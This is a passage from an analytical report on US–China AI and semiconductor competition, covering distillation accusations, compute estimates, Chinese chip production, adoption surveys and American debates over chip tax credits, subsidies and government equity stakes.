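Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they have caught Chinese laboratories distilling their models through networks of accounts that hide who is using them, Chan reports. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters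 reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Both positions can be right, because using a standard technique on a rival's model without permission can still break a contract.

The effect of distillation is harder to determine. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot has said that its K3 model improved because of original design changes, not because it copied other models. The commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026) lists some of these changes in *Did Kimi K3.1 Pro Save Face?*, including a new way to adjust the model during training and a more efficient way for it to keep track of long texts. A company cannot obtain such methods by asking a chatbot questions, but a laboratory that invented them could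 still have trained its model on a rival's answers.

She also cites the timing of Chinese releases. American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation over the summer, and for about two months Chinese companies released no flagship models. Many people took this as proof that the companies had lost their main source of progress. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's measure was 64 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 for K3. This is evidence against the view that Chinese models are mostly copies, but it is not conclusive, because Moonshot could have collected its training data before the defences improved or found a way around them.

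Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a commanding lead by 2028 if it disrupted distillation and tightened chip controls. The company competes with Chinese model developers, so it would gain from both policies. According to Parekh's *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Washington and the laboratories acted at the same time in November against distillation, chip smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. The results will be a better test of how much Chinese laboratories depend on these practices. If the gap between American and Chinese models stays at a few months through 2027, Chinese laboratories needed them less than their critics think.

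If distillation, or training on the answers of American models, helped Chinese developers, then China owes part of its position in AI to the American investors who paid for those models. That part can be explained without Chinese subsidies.

### Computing power

Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China are based on customs records and estimates of the chips China makes itself. Their ratio is about seven to one, the same as Wang's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. China's share is smaller when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies.

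The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries over the internet. ServerNews' *China Bypasses US Sanctions Through the Clouds* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's middle estimate implies a total of about 2 million in China at the end of 2025, so the chips rented in 2026 would add about half as much again. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, but they have more than a count of the chips in China suggests.

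American companies paid for the American lead in AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest of them to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose quickly while the share held by governments and universities shrank. The federal government's most important contribution was probably its export controls, which kept the best chips out of the Chinese market and cost taxpayers almost nothing.

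Public bodies have played a larger part in building data centres in China than in the United States. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes the expansion as led by government across the regions. Huawei's complex at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the limits of what buildings and power can achieve on their own. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity by counting and measuring the cooling units in satellite images, since AI chips give off a lot of heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. The three already running probably have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000).

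Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. Several other buildings at Horinger have so little cooling that they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips.

Electricity is the one AI input that China has in greater supply than the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's construction of power plants could help to narrow the gap. Chan calculates that in four years China added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. State-owned companies built much of it, which makes it one of the largest public contributions to Chinese AI, although planners also meant it to supply factories and homes. The benefit is modest so far because chips are scarcer than power, but it will grow if Chinese fabs can make many more chips.

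### Chinese AI chips

Chinese-designed chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. These figures, which Chan takes from the research firm IDC, suggest that China is becoming more self-reliant. But Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI, that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

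The two sets of figures are consistent because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China, and because a company's market share can rise when a competitor leaves. Suppose Nvidia sells 90 chips in China and local companies sell 10. If export controls cut Nvidia's sales to 14, the local companies' share rises from 10% to about 42%, even though they still sell only 10. Chinese output has also grown a good deal, so Nvidia's lost sales explain only some of the rise in market share. Huawei plans to make 750,000 of its newest processors this year and the chip designer Cambricon 500,000.

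State support explains more about China's supply of domestic AI chips than about any other part of its AI industry. State funds helped to build the fabs, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to buy Chinese processors, and some provinces cut power bills for data centres that use them. Chip designers that look private also have state investors. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that sells ownership data, traces the shareholders of Biren and Moore Threads back to the Big Fund and provincial investment vehicles. Without this support, Chinese laboratories would have had almost no chips to buy when Washington cut off their access to Nvidia's. The domestic supply is still small, and their best models still rely heavily on foreign chips.

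### Does China aim at wide use and America at the frontier?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI that will improve factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work. CSIS describes a similar contrast, quoting Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu, who argue that AGI distracts American companies while China concentrates on practical uses. If this is right, a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models matters less than it seems, because China is competing on practical uses instead.

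The argument describes official policy well, since Beijing's AI Plus plan sets targets for use rather than model scores, but it describes Chinese companies less well. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek remained committed to AGI, and Alibaba also talks about pursuing it. Chan attributes part of the Chinese emphasis on cheap, efficient models to a shortage of chips and capital. A laboratory with a seventh of the computing power has good reason to compete in other ways. In the United States, private companies chose to pursue the frontier without a government plan directing them to do so.

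If China's emphasis on use were working, it should show up in adoption. CSIS collected three surveys.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

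China is ahead on one of the three measures of AI use, level on another and behind on the third. In the first survey, American organisations were slightly more likely to have fully put AI into practice, so some of the Chinese lead may come from small trials. McKinsey found that 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI regularly for work, including 25% and 15% who used it only for work. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, but a smaller share of Chinese people use AI. Microsoft starts from data on its own software, which may miss many Chinese people who use local apps on their phones.

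None of these surveys can show whether state policy worked, because AI Plus began only in August 2025. China's industry ministry has its own count of manufacturers that use AI, but the United States has no count measured in the same way.

China has a clear lead in factory robots, with about 2.03 million at work in 2024 against 394,000 in the United States. That is good evidence of strength in automation, which Chinese governments have supported for years, but weaker evidence of strength in AI, because many of those robots repeat a fixed movement and don't depend on newer AI. The evidence is more mixed for robots that do. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while Chan regards Tesla and Google's Waymo as the world's leaders in self-driving cars.

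Chinese models have spread widely abroad, including in the United States. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, have passed those of American ones, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Price is a large part of the appeal. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. CSIS points out that some American adoption therefore runs on Chinese models, which makes it hard to judge which country is ahead by comparing national adoption rates. For example, an American company that runs Qwen on its own machines raises the American adoption rate without paying Alibaba.

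## Should either country copy the other?

Many Americans who worry about competition with China want Washington to copy Beijing's patience. They argue that chips and other strategic technologies need public support for a decade or more, which China provides and the United States does not. Without steadier funding, they say, the United States will fall behind.

Park reports that Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, thinks China is using the same strategy in chips that it used in flat screens. China made almost no flat screens in 2004, but twenty years later, after heavy spending by central and local governments, it had 72% of the world market for liquid-crystal displays. Samsung and LG left that business for a newer kind of screen, and Chinese companies are now following them there.

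### Do chips need a decade of public money?

A company that starts behind its rivals can lose money for years before it matches their costs. CXMT survived that period because Hefei and the state funds kept funding it. But most long-term investment in technology is private. TSMC pays for new processes largely out of its profits, and American AI developers have raised far more from private investors than any government has offered them.

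Public money also cannot supply customers. The German government pledged nearly €10 billion towards a €30 billion Intel fab in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. Martín Espejo concludes from this and Intel's delays in Ohio that subsidies can persuade companies to announce factories, but that a competitive chip industry also needs orders, suppliers and trained workers.

Supporters of subsidies have a good reply, which is that subsidies influence where companies build. TSMC can put a fab in any of several countries, so it compares costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports in *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* that building a fab and running it for ten years costs at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. It attributes 40% to 70% of the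 gap to government incentives.

If a fab costs $100 in Asia, it costs $130 in the United States, and incentives account for $12 to $21 of the $30 difference. If half of the American cost is buildings and machines that qualify for the chip investment credit, the credit is worth about $16 at the old 25% rate and $23 at the current 35% rate. If Congress only wants to offset other governments' subsidies, the old rate was about right, even before counting grants.

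This argument for support holds for as long as other governments keep paying subsidies, so it has no natural end date.

### Is China as patient as it looks?

China's central government has been patient in supporting chips, but its cities, whose funds are short-lived, often have not. In *The Real China Model*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Wang and Kroeber (2025) credit the country's rise more to patient investment in "deep infrastructure" than to planners picking the right industries. They include transport, digital networks, electricity and an experienced industrial workforce of more than 70 million people in this infrastructure. Every year for a quarter of a century, China has added enough power plants to match Britain's entire supply. Companies can use this infrastructure without persuading officials that they deserve help.

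Wang and Kroeber compare two phone makers that wanted to build electric cars. Xiaomi announced its plan in 2021, was selling cars three years later, and set a speed record for electric vehicles at a German racetrack in 2025. Apple had far more money but gave up in 2024 after ten years of work. Wang and Kroeber attribute Apple's failure to the lack of an American energy system and manufacturing base that it could draw on. A comparison of two companies can't prove this, and Tesla has built electric cars in the United States. But the explanation is a plausible account of why so many Chinese companies can enter a new industry quickly.

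The explanation fits chips less well. Martín Espejo cites research showing that Chinese clean-energy companies cut costs mainly through fast expansion, local suppliers and fierce competition among hundreds of firms. Those conditions were missing in chips, where state money achieved much less.

### Do American subsidies really end?

Some critics think American subsidies last too long. When the Senate passed the CHIPS Act, Hodge (2022), in *Chips Are Down in Semiconductor Tax World*, predicted that chips would join wool, mohair and helium as industries that taxpayers support forever. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes subsidies for renewable energy, points to the tax credit for wind power, which Congress enacted in 1992 with an expiry date and then repeatedly renewed.

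However, a subsidy can last thirty years without companies ever having been able to count on it for that long. Each time a credit nears its expiry date, investors have to guess what Congress will do, and sometimes they guess wrong. In 2025 a growing number of House Republicans warned that they might oppose their party's budget bill if it cut the clean-energy credits, according to Semafor's *Inflation Reduction Act exposes US taxpayers to potentially unlimited liability*. Congress cut many of those credits anyway. American support often lasts a long time, but Congress seldom promises it in advance, and companies need that promise when they plan a fab.

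### Would steadier money keep the United States ahead?

The United States leads in AI models with very little public money, so the warning about falling behind does not apply to every strategic technology. The warning is more convincing for chip packaging, where the country has only 3% of world capacity and private investors have long preferred Asia.

Money may not be the main constraint for the United States. Wang and Kroeber point out that Biden's programme to bring internet service to almost every American had connected nobody by the time he left office. They recommend long-term public investment in power, transport and data networks, as well as easier permits, more research funding and more skilled immigration. They also say Washington should accept some waste but should not copy China's spending on every system.

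Kennedy argues that how far the United States advances in absolute terms matters at least as much as its lead over China. He also counts large-scale production and wide use of a technology as parts of leadership, and warns that policies to promote one part can work against another.

### Patience with the wrong company

A government that keeps its promises for fifteen years can still back the wrong companies. Suppose it supports ten chipmakers at $1 billion a year each. Four will succeed if they get ten years of funding and six will fail regardless, but nobody can tell at the start which are which.

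| Rule | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all ten for ten years | $100 billion | 4 | $25 billion |
| Drop the six failures after three years | $58 billion | 4 | $14.5 billion |
| Drop the six failures and, by mistake, one slow success | $51 billion | 3 | $17 billion |
| Stop funding everyone after three years | $30 billion | 0 | No successes |

The government does best when it makes a long commitment and reviews companies along the way. But officials must be able to tell a slow company from a hopeless one. CXMT lost money for most of its history and might well have failed a review after three years.

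Chinese officials have been slow to drop failing companies, but prosecutors have been more active. Wang and Kroeber count more than a dozen senior chip-industry figures jailed for corruption since 2022, and two serving industry ministers lost their posts over graft. Prosecution deters theft, but it gives an honest manager little reason to stop funding a hopeless fab. Competition also removes weak companies slowly. As Beijing withdrew subsidies from electric cars, the number of producers fell only from 57 in 2022 to 49 in 2025, and two-thirds of those still sold fewer than 10,000 cars a month.

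The United States relies more on companies to end their own failing projects. A chipmaker that claims the 35% credit still pays the other 65% of the cost, so it has good reason to abandon a fab that will never have customers. Grants also have milestones, although the government dropped most of Intel's. The credit's expiry date is much cruder because it cuts off good and bad projects alike.

Companies and their supporters also press to widen a subsidy once it exists. Leddy reports that a pair of bills before Congress would make clear that the chip credit covers factories in space. OpenAI has asked for the credit to cover data centres. If the credit were permanent, Congress would lose a regular occasion to refuse such requests.

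### What American groups want

In May 2026 a coalition led by the Semiconductor Industry Association asked congressional leaders to extend and expand the semiconductor tax credit, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC Signs Letter to Congress on AMIC Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026). Three days later SEMI and 23 of its member companies sent their own letter.

ITIF supports extending the 25% credit through at least the end of the decade because it is predictable. Applicants for grants did not know how much they would receive or when, but they knew they could claim 25% of their qualifying costs. ITIF also wants a 25% credit for research on chip design, which can cost more than $725 million for a single 2-nanometre chip. The case for that credit is weaker because the United States already has about half of the world's chip design.

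Scholars at the Cato Institute want Congress to let the credit lapse and rely on tax rules that treat all industries alike. Michel (2024), in *Tax Cuts are Better than Central Planning*, credits the 2017 tax law, which let companies deduct the full cost of new investments at once, with expanding domestic investment. A Cato post, reprinted in the Washington Examiner as *Politics, not economics, motivates semiconductor subsidies*, also suggests more skilled immigration and freer trade as alternatives. On this view, politicians prefer subsidies because changes in deductions don't come with ribbon-cutting ceremonies.

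Supporters of steady funding tend to overlook that Cato's approach, a general rule with many beneficiaries, is harder for one administration to withdraw. The Joint Economic Committee draws on research by the economist Robert Pindyck to argue that uncertain policy makes companies delay investment. But deducting costs at once is worth only about 2% of a machine's price, while the chip credit is worth 35%. Which amount seems right depends on whether one thinks the country needs fabs at home for security or can safely buy chips from Taiwan.

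Kennedy would choose industry by industry. He thinks the United States is most likely to need industrial policy where China has already succeeded and disrupted the world market, as in electric cars. Industrial policy may also help in semiconductors, where China has caused disruption without catching up. He thinks it would be less valuable, and perhaps harmful, in pharmaceuticals and commercial aircraft, where China has caused little disruption. Congress did nearly the reverse in July 2025, when it raised the chip credit and ended the tax credits for buyers of electric cars.

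### Should the government own shares?

Government shareholding divides both American parties. When the government took its stake in Intel, one Republican senator called it "a step towards socialism", while Ohio's two Republican senators, whose state is waiting for an Intel fab, praised it, according to WYSU's *Ohio's Republican senators praise Trump-announced deal giving U.S. 10% stake in Intel* (2025). According to Chalfant's *Uncommon bonds* (2025), the independent senator Bernie Sanders had argued years earlier that taxpayers should receive shares in the chip companies they subsidise.

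Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the CHIPS Act, said the Intel stake "was not the intent of the law" but could serve the law's security aims, according to Fox Business' *Republicans clash over Trump's Intel stake*. Mark Warner, a Democrat who also helped write the act, said equity "may or may not be the right approach". He was more worried about selling advanced chips to China, which he said would erode the value of any investment at home (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Intel Corp* (2025)).

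ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) makes the economic case against taking shares in exchange for grants. Grants exist to offset what other governments offer chipmakers. If Intel has to issue new shares in return for a grant, its existing shareholders own less of the company, and it will find it harder to raise money from investors later.

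Buying shares in a company subsidizes it only if the government pays more than the shares are worth. If the government pays $1 billion for shares worth $1 billion, the company has raised capital but received no subsidy, so nothing offsets the higher cost of building in the United States. If it pays $1 billion for shares worth $600 million, the other $400 million works like a grant. Shares therefore suit a company that cannot find investors at a fair price, while a grant or credit suits one that has investors but would rather build in Taiwan. In 2025, Intel arguably could not find investors at a fair price, but TSMC has always been able to.

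Owning shares also gives officials a reason to favour a company. The US government owns part of Intel, so it gains when the Pentagon or a company seeking a tariff exemption buys from Intel instead of a rival. It has no seat on Intel's board, which limits its formal power, but it can still favour Intel as a customer or regulator.

### Are the two systems becoming alike?

Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says Washington has begun to "take a leaf out of China's playbook" (Li and Wong, *From Intel to lithium, Trump borrows Beijing's industrial playbook in US-China race*). A month before the Intel deal, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of convertible stock in MP Materials, a rare earths producer, and became its largest shareholder. Officials later considered taking a stake of up to 10% in Lithium Americas, which is developing a mine in Nevada. Both governments now aim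 most of their subsidy measures at advanced or dual-use technology.

Beijing has moved in the other direction on some points. It has cut cash grants, made its general tax deduction for research more generous, and told officials to tolerate honest losses, as a venture capitalist would. It also relies on banks, insurers and state-owned companies for off-budget money. Washington has its own ways around the annual budget. The chip credit has no spending cap, tariff exemptions need no appropriation, and the administration acquired its Intel shares with money Congress had already provided for grants. The cost of industrial policy has become harder to see in both countries.

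The two governments have very different power over investors. Beijing can expect China Life to invest 5 billion yuan in chips and describe the investment as a duty. Washington owns no comparable insurer or commercial bank, so it has to pay or threaten private companies, and unhappy shareholders can sue it. American cities also don't run hundreds of investment funds, as Chinese cities do. The two countries' policies are converging in their targets and some of their tools, but the institutions that carry them out still differ greatly. Martín Espejo similarly argues that subsidizing the same technologies does not give countries the same ability to make them.

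### What could Beijing borrow?

Chinese officials, including Xi, criticise their own system more often for duplication than for excessive spending. Some Chinese economists go further. In a 2016 debate at Peking University, Zhang Weiying argued that officials cannot foresee which technologies will matter and that subsidies teach companies to seek favours. Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, replied that the first company to enter a new industry bears costs that benefit its imitators, so the state should compensate it.

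Zhang's objection applies strongly to state venture capital. A founder whose investors are nearly all connected to the government has to satisfy officials as well as customers. Lin's argument supports paying pioneers, but not necessarily having the state choose them one at a time.

Beijing could meet both concerns by copying the American chip credit. Unlike China's tax holiday, a refundable credit would give a fab money before it makes a profit. City funds would not have to choose which fabs to support, and the company would still have to risk its own money. But the state would have to pay the credit in cash, which it is short of, and would lose some control over where factories go.

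Chinese leaders may also see little reason to change. Wang and Kroeber think the leaders are willing to accept slower growth, falling prices and irritated trading partners in exchange for self-sufficiency. Households bear much of the burden. Services employ about 60% of China's urban workers and supplied all of its net new jobs over the past decade, yet the state regulates them tightly while it supports factories.

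### Ways to make American support last

Congress could lengthen its commitments in several ways, each of which would give up something it now has.

| Device | What would become steadier | What Congress would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the chip credit into the 2030s | Support for fabs that companies cannot start before 2027 | Control over the total cost |
| Provide ten years of grant and research money at once | Budgets for laboratories and long projects | Its yearly chance to change course |
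| Create an independent investment fund | Investments that outlast a president | Much of its say over who receives money |

Extending the credit is the simplest option, and several bills would do it. The House bill, *H.R. 6055* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would extend it through 2031, while Gelsinger wants 2032. The Treasury expects the existing credit to cost $11 billion in its most expensive year. Five more years at that annual cost would total $55 billion, more than the whole CHIPS fund, and the total would be higher if companies built more. Congress could limit the cost by announcing now that the credit's rate will fall in stages, which would also give companies a schedule to plan around.

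Congress has to pass a government funding measure by 11 December, according to WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026), and floor time is short. The measure could include an extension if the leaders of both parties agreed.

Providing money for ten years at once would build on the CHIPS Act, which fixed five years of funding. It would help research most, because a laboratory cannot keep its scientists if its budget might be halved any autumn. But it would not stop a new administration from changing how the money is spent. Natcast lost its award even though Congress had already provided the funds, so ten-year funding would need rules on when an agency may cancel an award, though stricter rules would also make it harder to cancel bad awards.

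An independent fund could hold the government's shares in Intel and other companies, sell them when prices were good, and reinvest the proceeds, much as China's Big Fund does. Congress would have to create it by law, given the Justice Department's view that Commerce needed specific permission to set up Natcast. Congress would also have to protect the fund's managers from being fired for unwelcome decisions. That protection would let them hold investments for longer, but it would also make their mistakes harder to correct, and the Big Fund's corruption cases show how much damage insiders can do when few outsiders can judge their investments. Open accounts and a fixed closing date would reduce that risk, though a closing date would also bring back some of the pressure to sell early that China's local funds face.
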